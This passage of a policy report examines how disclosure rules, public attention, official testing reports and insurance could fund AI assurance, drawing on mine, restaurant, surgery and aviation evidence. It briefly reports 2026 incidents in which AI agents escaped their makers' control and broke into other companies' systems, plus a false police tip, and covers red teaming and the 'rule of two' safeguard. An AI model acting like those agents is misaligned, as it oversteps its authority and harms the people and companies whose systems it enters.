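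In the $5 million safety investment example, disclosure would have to raise the developer's share of a loss from 10% to over 25%. The Home Depot study suggests that customers alone are unlikely to raise it that much. A business that buys AI may be quicker to leave than a Home Depot shopper, particularly if the incident exposed its own data, but nobody has yet shown this.

Investors react more visibly, though their reaction is usually small. The Toxic Release Inventory requires American companies that pollute above a threshold to tell the Environmental Protection Agency what they release and how much. Romanosky and colleagues cite Hamilton (1995), who found that the first disclosure cut the companies' share prices by 0.3% on the day, an average loss of $4.1 million in market value. They also cite Konar and Cohen (1997), who found that the companies whose shares fell most went on to reduce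 their emissions most.

This apparent success is uncertain because the companies supply the emissions figures themselves. A company can lower its reported total by installing a filter or by changing how it estimates its releases, and both appear as a reduction in the data. The companies with the worst share-price falls may also have had the most pollution to cut. The mine study is stronger because government inspectors counted the violations.

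The SEC's 2023 rule on cyber incidents relies on investors too, since its four-day deadline applies only to incidents a company judges material, meaning important to investors. Some companies at first used the new disclosure item for incidents they had not judged material. In May 2024 Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC's corporation finance division, encouraged companies to report those under a different item so that investors would not confuse them with material incidents.

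This evidence shows what companies file, not how secure they are. The rule reached nearly all public companies within about six months, so researchers have few similar companies not covered by it to use as a comparison. Older research gives some idea of how investors might respond. In a 2006 study cited by Romanosky and colleagues, share prices fell by 0.6% on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach, but the effect did not last.

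### When the score improves but safety may not

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades to display in their windows. Inspectors had visited restaurants for years, but customers had rarely seen the results. The county's supervisors voted for the grades within a month of a television report that used hidden cameras to show filthy kitchens.

Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) found that, across 13,544 restaurants, inspection scores rose by about 5% after restaurants had to disclose their hygiene grades. A restaurant's revenue had not depended on its hygiene score before the grades, but afterwards an A brought in 5% more revenue than a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness also fell by 20% relative to the rest of California, which suggested that kitchens really had become cleaner.

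Nearly 30 places around the world have since adopted restaurant grading. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that officials or commentators had cited the Los Angeles illness result in 61% of the policy debates they identified. They had planned to use the same measure, hospital admissions, in a Seattle trial, and began to look into the Los Angeles result when they realised how erratic admissions were.

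Using hospital data from 1983 to 2009 and separate records of reported illnesses, Ho and colleagues found that a huge salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before Los Angeles County introduced grades. The main source seems to have been a single large egg ranch. Illness was already falling as the outbreak faded, and it also fell in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading policies. In 1998, reported salmonella cases per person dropped by about 20% in Los Angeles County and 41% in Orange County, which had no grades. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if it had introduced grades in 1998, they found a similar apparent effect. After they corrected the statistical model, the effect in Los Angeles disappeared.

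Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply under the same title. They wrote that the fall in illness was pronounced compared with central and northern California, but accepted that it was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. This is possible, but the egg outbreak explains both the same pattern and why the fall started early. The claim that grades reduced illness is therefore unproven. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue.

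Scores can also rise because inspectors become more generous. *Fudging the Nudge*, a study of over 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions, describes serious flaws in how grading works in practice. The Transparency Policy Project reports that Daniel Ho found grade inflation in San Diego and significant inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. There would be the same pressure to inflate an AI safety score if the developer could choose who awarded it.

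In heart surgery, disclosure did harm. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for coronary bypass operations, first by hospital and then also by surgeon. The states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can see risks that the data don't include, so they could improve their scores by turning away risky patients.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2002) studied elderly Medicare patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994. It included everyone who came to hospital with a heart attack, so patients whom surgeons turned away stayed in the data. In the two states with report cards, bypass patients became 2% to 5% healthier relative to those elsewhere, as measured by their earlier hospital use, but heart attack patients as a whole did not. More people had bypass surgery, but the extra operations all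 went to healthier patients, who gained no measurable benefit. Sicker patients became less likely to get angioplasty, the main alternative, and their rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points.

One benefit was that teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases, treated more of the sickest patients. Mukamel, Weimer and colleagues found in *Quality Report Cards, Selection of Cardiac Surgeons, and Racial Disparities* that the published ratings influenced which surgeons treated patients in New York, so the information reached people who could use it. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards left patients worse off overall, at least in the short run. Other researchers had reported lower death rates after bypass surgery in New York, but that rate can fall just because the riskiest patients don't have surgery.

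AI developers could improve their incident records in a similar way. A company that stops running realistic hacking tests will have fewer escaped agents to report, but it will know less about what its models can do. A firm that sells refund agents could turn away retailers that attract many fraudsters, even though those retailers most need a well-tested agent. A fair comparison of incident records would have to adjust for how hard the work was, and New York's health officials could not do this well enough even for a standard operation with a clear outcome.

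### Confidential reports and independent investigations

Report cards on surgeons seem to change behaviour only when the public can see them, both by improving care and by leading surgeons to avoid sick patients. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) draws this conclusion from two studies. A confidential system lacks this public pressure but may get more honest information. American aviation has a confidential system alongside a public one for investigating accidents.

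NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew use it to report mistakes and near misses. NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding reports to a public database. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, even if the FAA learns of the violation from someone else. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

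ASRS produces early warnings. If several crews report taking the same wrong turn at an airport, NASA can alert the people responsible for the signs before two aircraft collide on a runway. ASRS is not designed to show passengers which airline is safest.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) establishes why an accident happened. It is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and its investigators can examine the wreckage and flight recorders themselves. They publish the evidence, a probable cause and recommendations to prevent a repeat. The NTSB can't fine an airline or force the FAA to act. Federal law bars its reports from use as evidence in lawsuits for damages, but victims can still prove the facts by other means. A narrow safe harbour for AI incident reports would work similarly.

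There is no reliable estimate of how many lives either body has saved, because both cover the whole country and flying became safer for many other reasons. Both bodies also depend on conditions that AI lacks. Pilots have a personal reason to report because they have their own licences to protect, whereas the AI reporting laws put the duty on companies. An aircraft's flight recorder survives most crashes, while an AI developer decides how long to keep an agent's logs.

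A rise in ASRS reports or AI incident reports could mean more danger, more activity, better detection or greater trust in the people who receive them, so the number of reports doesn't measure safety. Recorded data breaches rose after states passed notification laws because companies had to disclose breaches they could previously have kept quiet. Romanosky and colleagues therefore studied identity theft instead of counting breaches. If New York received 10 AI incident reports in 2027 and 20 in 2028, its officials could not conclude that AI had become twice as dangerous. They would also need to know how many tasks AI agents had carried out and how closely developers had watched them.

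### How the AI reporting laws compare

Public disclosure is most likely to work when people can compare companies on the same measure, when someone who sees the result can act on it, and when withholding results is risky for a company. These conditions are an interpretation of a handful of studies and are untested as a set. The surgery report cards largely met them but still did harm because surgeons could game the measure.

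Investors in mining companies could see violations that federal inspectors had recorded under one set of rules. The AI reporting laws do not provide a comparable measure. The states' summaries are anonymised, so readers could not tell from them whether one AI developer had a better record than another. The EU's broader definition should bring in more reports, but it doesn't provide a common failure rate either.

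The state reports are also confidential, so customers and investors can't respond to them as diners or mutual funds did. Officials can respond by writing better rules or referring a case for enforcement, but that is slower than a fall in sales and requires staff who understand the reports.

How information is presented can matter as much as whether people can access it. In *Digitizing Disclosure*, researchers worked with San Francisco and the review site Yelp to show hygiene scores where people choose restaurants. Purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others, and a prominent alert for the worst offenders reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants with an alert also became less likely to receive a second one. A yearly PDF about AI on a state website is unlikely to have a similar effect.

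Lawmakers could follow the mine rule by requiring public companies to list AI incidents in their financial reports. The mine rule has no materiality test, so a company must disclose a violation even if it is too small to affect its finances. This would matter for AI because a company as large as Alphabet could have many alarming near misses that make no difference to its profits. But the requirement would not cover developers that stay private, and it would have to define incidents in a way that did not reward companies for testing less.

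AI differs most from mining in how the government enforces incident reporting. Federal inspectors must visit surface mines at least twice a year and underground mines at least four times, and failing to report an injury can lead to prison. No inspector regularly visits AI developers to look for unreported incidents. New York's small fines deter even less if the state is unlikely to discover a hidden incident. Inspectors with access to logs could make discovery more likely, and they would also give the state a count of incidents that did not depend on what developers chose to look for.

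## How public attention to AI risk rises, fades and can be kept up

Public attention can push governments to pay for assurance that companies won't buy for themselves, but it tends to fade, often before governments have budgeted the money. Political scientists have studied this pattern for more than fifty years, mostly in environmental policy and after disasters, and pollsters now have several years of comparable data on AI.

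### The issue-attention cycle

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the American economist Anthony Downs argued that public interest in a domestic problem tends to go through five stages:

1. A bad situation exists and specialists worry about it, but the public takes little notice.
2. Something dramatic alarms people, and they become enthusiastic about solving the problem quickly.
3. They realise what a solution would cost, both in money and in benefits they would have to give up.
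4. Interest declines as some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and others get bored.
5. The issue enters a long limbo with brief revivals, while the agencies and programmes from the years of enthusiasm carry on working.

Downs thought an issue was most likely to follow this course if most people suffered little from it, if its causes benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if it wasn't exciting enough to hold an audience. The danger of rogue AI agents fits the first two conditions fairly well but the third less well, because AI companies make news almost every week. Job losses from AI might not fit the first condition, since they could hurt a large part of the population.

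Downs based the issue-attention cycle on his own impressions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas where the paper compared activity before and after the peak, it was on average 66% higher afterwards. This matches Downs's prediction that a problem that has been through the cycle gets more attention than one the public has yet to discover.

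That average overstates how active some of the five areas were after their peaks. Transport, for example, had 20 changes in the decade before its peak and 22 in the period after it, but the later period was two and a half years longer. Much of the later activity also replaced existing organisations. In commerce, replacements made up 38% of the changes in the 1930s, when the New Deal created many new bodies, and 76% in the 1940s. One reason the researchers give is that governments make mistakes when they do a lot in a short time, and have to fix them later.

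Peters and Hogwood also compared these peaks with the answers to 79 opinion polls. In seven of twelve policy areas, public concern and government activity peaked in the same decade. In four others, including the environment, government activity peaked a decade later. This is some evidence that governments respond to the public, but when both peaked in the same decade, the data can't show which came first. The study also counts organisations but not their budgets, so an office with three employees and no money for testing would count as a survivor.

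### Events that put a problem on the agenda

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied the dramatic events that can start the cycle, looking at how American policymakers responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at about the same time.

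Birkland found that an event's consequences depended heavily on who was ready to use it. Hurricanes did enormous damage but led to little pressure for new policy, partly because few organised groups were campaigning for any. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, environmental groups were ready, and Congress already had proposals it had been arguing over for more than a decade. It passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. But even a dedicated tax can end once public attention fades. A tax of five cents on each barrel of oil began to pay into a fund for clean-ups and compensation, but it lapsed at the end of 1994, and oil companies did not start paying it again until 2006.

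The Hugging Face breach fits most of Birkland's definition. It was sudden and unusual, and it suggested that worse could follow. But OpenAI knew about it before the public did. This is typical of AI incidents, and it gives a developer time to prepare its account of what happened. Some people were also ready to use the event, such as Scott Wiener in California, who already had a stronger bill to point to.

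### Concern about AI and its place among voters' priorities

Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the results up to the survey of 22–28 June 2026. It covered 3,488 adults, and Pew Research Center (2026) puts the margin of error at 1.8 percentage points. These are the shares who were more concerned than excited:

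| Year | All adults | Ages 18–29 | Ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 47% |

Nearly all of the overall rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT became widely known. Overall concern has stayed roughly flat in the three years since, but who is worried has changed. Concern among adults under 30 has risen by 16 points since 2024, while among people aged 50 to 64 it has fallen by 12 points since 2023. The latest survey ended before OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach, so it doesn't measure how people reacted to that.

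Fox News, which asks registered voters a different question, found that 66% were concerned about AI, up from 63% the previous December and 56% in 2023. The two series' percentages aren't comparable, but both show a majority is uneasy.

When pollsters ask people to name the country's biggest problem, almost no one names AI. Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults between 1 and 19 July, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People could give any answer and name more than one problem. The nearest category to AI, "advancement of computers/technology", got less than 0.5%, or fewer than six people. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* lists it at 1% in August and September, after the news of the breach, but it was also at 1% in April, so the rise may mean nothing. In September, 31% named an economic problem and 30% named the government or poor leadership.

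Some people who worry about AI may have given an answer in another category, such as unemployment. That wouldn't change the result much, because only 1% named unemployment or jobs in September.

Polls before the November 2026 midterm elections also suggested that AI was not a top concern for voters. The economy came first in a Pew survey (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*), and the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led Gallup's list (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). In an AP-NORC survey that asked about AI, living costs ranked well ahead of it (EconoTimes, 2026, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*). On election day, about four in ten voters named the economy as the top issue and three in ten named the state of democracy (PBS News, 2026, *AP Voter Poll*). A politician can either support or neglect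 AI safety without losing many votes.

People can also worry about AI without demanding that it be tested. McClain and Park found that 71% of adults expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. A smaller share of workers, 27%, worry that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). A government could respond to these fears by paying for retraining, without changing its budget for AI evaluations.

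### The incidents of 2026 and the decisions that followed

Several governments acted on AI risk in the months around the summer's incidents. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that in September President Trump asked leading companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, after alarming reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control. In October, Britain promised an extra £120 million to its AI Security Institute, which tests powerful models before release. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes mounting pressure on governments after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

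| 2026 | Incidents and disclosures | Government decisions |
|---|---|---|
| June | No major disclosure yet, but growing worry about the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model | US executive order sets up classified testing; officials reportedly tell the US testing centre to pause its public reports |
| July | OpenAI announces the Hugging Face breach; other developers find similar cases | The US testing centre's director resigns |
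| September | Reports of escaped agents continue | Trump asks companies for a voluntary safety pact |
| October | Anthropic discloses the visa applications and the false police tip | US agencies publish voluntary guidance on incidents; Britain promises more money for testing |

The order of events makes it plausible that the incidents sped up some of these decisions. The evidence is strongest for the American guidance on incidents, which covered the same kind of failure that had been in the news. The British case is less clear, because the government might have planned the increase before July. It announced the money days before its annual budget, which would have come in October anyway, and its statement referred broadly to cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats.

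A more general problem is that AI models were becoming more capable throughout the year. More capable agents can cause more incidents and also give officials other reasons to act, so incidents and government action could have increased together even if no minister had read about Hugging Face. The American executive order came before the breach, which shows that governments didn't need the breach to take an interest. Researchers also lack a good comparison group like the one they had for mines, because the news reached every country at once. A draft British budget from June would be better evidence than headlines, because if it already contained the £120 million, the incidents didn't cause the increase.

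Britain's was the only decision in the table that put new money into testing, and the sum was fixed. The American pact and guidance were voluntary, and the administration hasn't said how it will monitor companies' compliance with the pact. It is too early to say whether attention to the incidents has lasted, since the first anniversary of the breach is in July 2027.

### Databases of incidents

A public record of AI incidents can keep attention going between scandals. The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, relies largely on volunteers and the press. Anyone can submit a report, usually a link to a news article. An editor then decides whether it describes an event in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. If it does, the editor creates a new incident or adds the report to an existing one, so one incident can have dozens of reports.

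The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a more automated system. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor searches large numbers of news articles for ones that seem to describe harm, or a risk of harm, from AI. The software groups articles about the same event and sorts the events by features such as industry and type of harm. It is much faster than human editors, but it can misread an article or record one event as two.

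Both systems depend on what journalists find worth reporting. If the retailer's refund agent wrongly refuses ten thousand customers $20 each, probably no one will write about it and the databases won't record it, but if it insults one customer in verse, newspapers around the world could publish the screenshot the same day. Incidents that involve famous companies, celebrities or the English language are more likely to be recorded, while harms that victims can't trace to an AI system have almost no chance. Matias and Zhang add that transparency efforts will be unreliable until there are standards for reporting and analysing incidents.

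The databases are therefore no better than official reports as a measure of risk, but they are useful for measuring attention. If a typical incident drew twenty articles in 2026 and a similar one draws two in 2028, interest has probably faded, even if the databases list more incidents. They are also good catalogues of how AI fails. An engineer about to release a refund agent can look up what went wrong with earlier customer service bots, and doesn't need to know how common each failure is.

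### Company scorecards

Scorecards create news on a schedule, without waiting for an accident. They also let readers compare companies on the same measure.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project, scores AI developers on 100 questions about what they disclose, such as where their training data came from and how they test for risks. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. For the second round, the researchers asked companies for information, and the companies disclosed things they had not published before. This is fairly direct evidence that a scorecard can change what companies publish, at least while researchers are asking them for information.

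The improvement didn't last, and in the December 2025 edition the average was down to about 40. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and the French developer Mistral's fell from 55 to 18. Part of the fall is because the researchers had made the questions more demanding. But IBM scored 95 on the same questions, so the other companies could have disclosed much more.

A panel of experts grades companies for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Between the December 2024 and December 2025 editions, Anthropic rose from C to C+, OpenAI from D+ to C+, Google DeepMind from D+ to C, and Meta from F to D. No company got better than a D in the later edition for its plans to keep very powerful AI under control. It is hard to say how much of the improvement the index caused, because the institute changed its criteria and some of its judges between editions, and new laws began to require safety documents.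 The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI development, which gives a company with a poor grade an easy reason to dismiss the index.

Both scorecards depend heavily on what companies publish or tell the graders. A developer can raise its grade by publishing a better safety policy, even if it doesn't follow that policy any more closely. Independent auditors could check whether companies follow their policies, but a scorecard is much cheaper, and auditors can use it to decide where to look.

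### How information changes beliefs

In three survey experiments, headlines about an AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about harms that are already happening, such as biased hiring software. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report the experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), which tests some researchers' concern that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. They randomly assigned about 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain to read headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits of AI. Participants remained more worried about present harms than about catastrophe throughout.

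This is good evidence against the strongest version of the worry, because random assignment rules out most other explanations. But it doesn't settle the matter for governments or newsrooms, because money spent on one problem can't also be spent on another, even though a person can often worry about both.

The experiment measured beliefs soon after people had read the headlines, so it provides little evidence of how long the effect lasts. Experiments on other political topics give a rough idea. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby randomly assigned thousands of Americans to read an opinion article and surveyed them again later. Roughly half of the initial change in opinion remained after ten days, and most of that half lasted a month. The effect of an article on tax policy may not be a good guide to the effect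 of one on rogue AI, and a month is much shorter than a budget cycle. Still, the effect of one strong article seems to last longer than a skeptic would expect.

Too much alarm can also backfire. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows complained that the media discover a problem, exaggerate it with the help of extremists, find a few doubters, announce a backlash, and then drop the subject. She had watched this happen twice with the environment. Her piece is an angry essay rather than a study, but the danger it describes is real for AI too. If campaigners predict a disaster by a certain year and it doesn't come, people may stop listening to more careful warnings. Forecasters who give a range of dates and publish their past errors stand to lose less credibility when a year passes without a disaster.

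People also focus on what they can see. EconoTimes reports a poll in which 72% opposed an AI data centre in their community. Residents can see a data centre and go to a planning meeting about it, but they have no comparable place to object when a company skips a model evaluation. Public pressure may therefore bring concessions on noise and electricity bills well before it brings money for testing.

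### The dispute over CAISI's reports

Regular official reports are probably the best way to keep up public attention, because they can inform the public about risks that nobody would otherwise see. The *International AI Safety Report* does this once a year by reviewing published research. A government testing centre can also report test results for models that outsiders can't examine before release.

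The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this work in the United States. In June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented a new executive order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was one of these officials, and the centre was expected to keep testing models internally. The order, dated 2 June, directed the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can hack. It let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

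Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. She told the *Journal* that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort."

CAISI still published some evaluations after the reported instruction. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model, is dated 8 July, about a month later. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model, followed later that month. Neither report included anything about the American models that had broken into other companies' systems. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna complained that even CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models had reportedly stopped covering propaganda and censorship, although the administration's own AI plan had called for that coverage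 (Khanna, 2026).

By November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and ABC News said it had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared officials might alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others thought closeness to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not respond to specific questions but pointed to its new task force and a report on risks that Trump had commissioned.

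Evaluators can reasonably keep some details secret, since a full account of how a model breaks into a power company's network could help someone do it, but that risk doesn't justify withholding every finding. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, argues in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) that published evaluations help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek helped businesses avoid unsafe products. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* offers a workable compromise by sharing results for named open models on hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty and on simulated attacks against whole networks.

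Congress could require the American centre to publish a summary of its results on a fixed date, leaving out details that would help an attacker and giving reasons for anything it withholds. A later administration could still write a dull report or leave the centre short of staff. But it would have to miss a public deadline to publish nothing, and journalists and members of Congress can notice that even in a year without an incident.

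## How insurance could pay for AI assurance, and the market today

Insurance premiums are due every year, whether or not AI is in the news. If insurers charged less to cover systems with good evidence of safety, their customers would have a reason to keep paying for tests and audits even when public attention fades. Insurers would also have a reason to check the evidence, because they lose money when it is wrong. So far, very little of the market works this way.

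### Why liability comes first

Liability insurance pays the damages that a company owes to other people, and usually its legal costs. A company that doesn't expect anyone to win a claim against it has little reason to buy this insurance. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), a paper about AI that does legal work, describes three reasons companies might start buying it. A law could require it, courts could start to hold companies responsible for their systems' errors, or companies could use it to advertise that they are reliable. Its value as advertising also depends partly on liability, since customers gain little from a company's insurance if the company would never have to pay them.

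Judgment-proof companies, which could never pay a large damages award, have little reason to buy liability insurance. Trout therefore thinks that only a legal requirement would make them buy it.

Courts and tribunals have begun to hold companies responsible for their AI. Air Canada had to pay a customer C$812 after its chatbot invented a refund policy. A September 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, cites a Wolfe Research estimate that consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits against American businesses in 2025, up 140% in a year. But many lawsuits fail or take years, and insurers haven't paid out much yet. In October John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, spoke of "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in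 Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

Contracts also affect who needs the insurance. OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the amount the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If the online retailer paid OpenAI $200,000 a year for the model behind its refund agent, and a fault in the model cost the retailer $10 million, the retailer could recover at most $200,000. CSIS notes that other model providers offer comparable terms, with an exception for intellectual property claims. A stranger harmed by the agent hasn't signed such a contract, so they can still try to sue OpenAI, but the retailer is the more obvious target.

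Government policy could soon weaken demand for insurance. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports that in November 2026, officials on President Trump's AI task force recommended easing liability to encourage disclosure. Companies would lose their main reason to buy insurance if such a change protected them from victims' claims, but they would still want it if the change protected them only from federal regulators, because victims could still sue.

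### What a safer system could save

Suppose the refund agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, perhaps by revealing customers' bank details. The expected loss is $200,000 a year. An insurer must charge more than that to pay its staff, hold capital against bad years and make a profit. The extra charge is called a *loading*, and in this example it is 40% of the expected loss.

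| | Without extra controls | With controls that halve the chance |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the loss | 2% | 1% |
| Expected loss | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Loading of 40% | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| Premium | $280,000 | $140,000 |

The controls save the retailer $140,000 a year. If they cost $50,000 a year to run and an independent assessment costs $60,000, the retailer saves a net $30,000 and will probably hire the assessor again at every renewal.

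The retailer gets this saving only if the insurer can verify the controls. Suppose half of the retailers applying for cover have the controls, but the insurer can't tell which ones. The average chance of a loss is 1.5%, so the insurer charges everyone $210,000. Careful retailers overpay by $70,000 and careless ones underpay by the same amount. If the careful ones then decide the policy is a bad deal and leave, the insurer has to raise the price to $280,000 for the rest. An assessment that the insurer trusts would prevent this.

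Actual savings may be smaller than in the example. An insurer does about as much paperwork for a safe customer as for an unsafe one. If the whole $80,000 loading were fixed, the premium would fall by only $100,000, which is less than the $110,000 the retailer spends. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security. A 25% discount would save the retailer $70,000. Buying less cover would also reduce the saving, roughly by half if the policy paid at most $5 million.

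*Underwriting the Agent Economy* is the most detailed plan so far for linking AI insurance to assurance. Its lead author, Cristian Trout, also wrote the earlier papers on regulation by insurance. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. The paper's 37 authors include employees of insurers, brokers, OpenAI and Anthropic, but those other than Trout don't necessarily endorse all of its claims.

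### Where evaluations and audits come in

**Underwriting** is how an insurer decides whether to cover a risk, on what terms and at what price. Insurers often rely on questionnaires, which applicants may misunderstand or answer dishonestly, but an auditor can check the answers. Trout and colleagues want underwriters to ask how independently an agent acts, who in the company manages its risks, and whether that person understands basic safeguards such as the "rule of two".

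This rule allows an agent at most two of three risky abilities: handling input from untrusted sources, reading private data, and communicating externally or making important changes. The retailer's refund agent has all three, because it reads messages from strangers, looks up their orders and sends money. An underwriter could refuse to cover the agent, or require human approval for large refunds and have an auditor confirm that this happens.

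**Pricing** needs an estimate of how often the agent will fail and how much each failure will cost. Trout and colleagues propose this formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

*Severity* is the cost of an incident, *probability* is the chance of an incident per unit of use, and *exposure* is how much the customer uses AI. If the agent handles twice as many refunds, exposure doubles. The *system* and *sector* factors adjust the price for the agent's design and the customer's industry. *Accumulation* adds an amount to the price for the chance that one fault will hit many customers at once.

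The insurer can estimate the probability from an evaluation. If engineers give the agent ten thousand realistic requests and it mishandles twenty, the insurer can start from a failure rate of 0.2%. To estimate severity, it can use red teaming, in which testers attack a system. The testers might find out whether a fraudster could talk the agent into paying out $500 or $50,000.

**Monitoring** matters because the retailer may change its agent the day after the policy starts. Trout and colleagues suggest repeating the technical tests about every three months and the full audit every year. A retailer that failed would have time to fix the problem before the insurer raised its premium or declined to renew. These checks would give assessors steady work but would be too expensive for many small customers. Trout and colleagues therefore expect AI and cloud providers to supply much of the evidence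 later, such as which model a customer runs and whether the customer has switched off the safety filters. Automating monitoring this way would make cover cheaper but would presumably reduce demand for human auditors.

**Claims** depend on what went wrong. Suppose the policy excludes failures of the underlying model, as Trout and colleagues recommend for now. If the agent invents a refund rule, someone has to work out whether the model or the retailer's software was responsible, perhaps by running the same request on the model alone. Finding the cause is often impossible without good logs, so insurers would need to require logging before they sold the policy.

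Trout and colleagues also want insurers to encourage or require a technical report before settling a major claim. This could pay for some of the investigations that the state reporting laws don't require. But they acknowledge that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, because a frank report can help the other side in court.

### Silent coverage and the new exclusions

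Most insurance for AI accidents is *silent coverage*, meaning the policy covers AI losses without mentioning AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that ordinary liability and cyber policies absorbed these losses because they did not exclude them. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent coverage. This figure can only be rough, since few insurers know which customers use agents. A 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London market, which CSIS cites, found that underwriters collected little data on customers' use of AI.

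Silent coverage may protect victims, but it does almost nothing for assurance, because an insurer that hasn't asked about an agent can't reward the agent's owner for testing it. It also leaves customers unsure what they have bought. Rosanes reported a warning that silent wording could lead to disputed claims (*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, September 2026).

An *exclusion* removes a kind of loss from a policy. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add three optional AI exclusions to general liability policies, the broad cover that most businesses carry. The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, wrote the forms. It shares the initials ISO with the international standards body but has no connection with it. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description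 of them:

| Form | Losses from generative AI that it excludes |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work |

If the refund agent falsely called a customer a thief, CG 40 47 could leave the retailer to pay the damages itself. If the agent sent money to a fraudster, the form would make no difference, because general liability insurance doesn't normally cover that kind of loss. The retailer would claim under its crime or cyber policy instead.

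Some insurers have written their own, broader exclusions. W. R. Berkley's exclusion applies to claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS calls this excessive, because a business could lose its coverage just because a plaintiff's lawyer mentions AI in a complaint.

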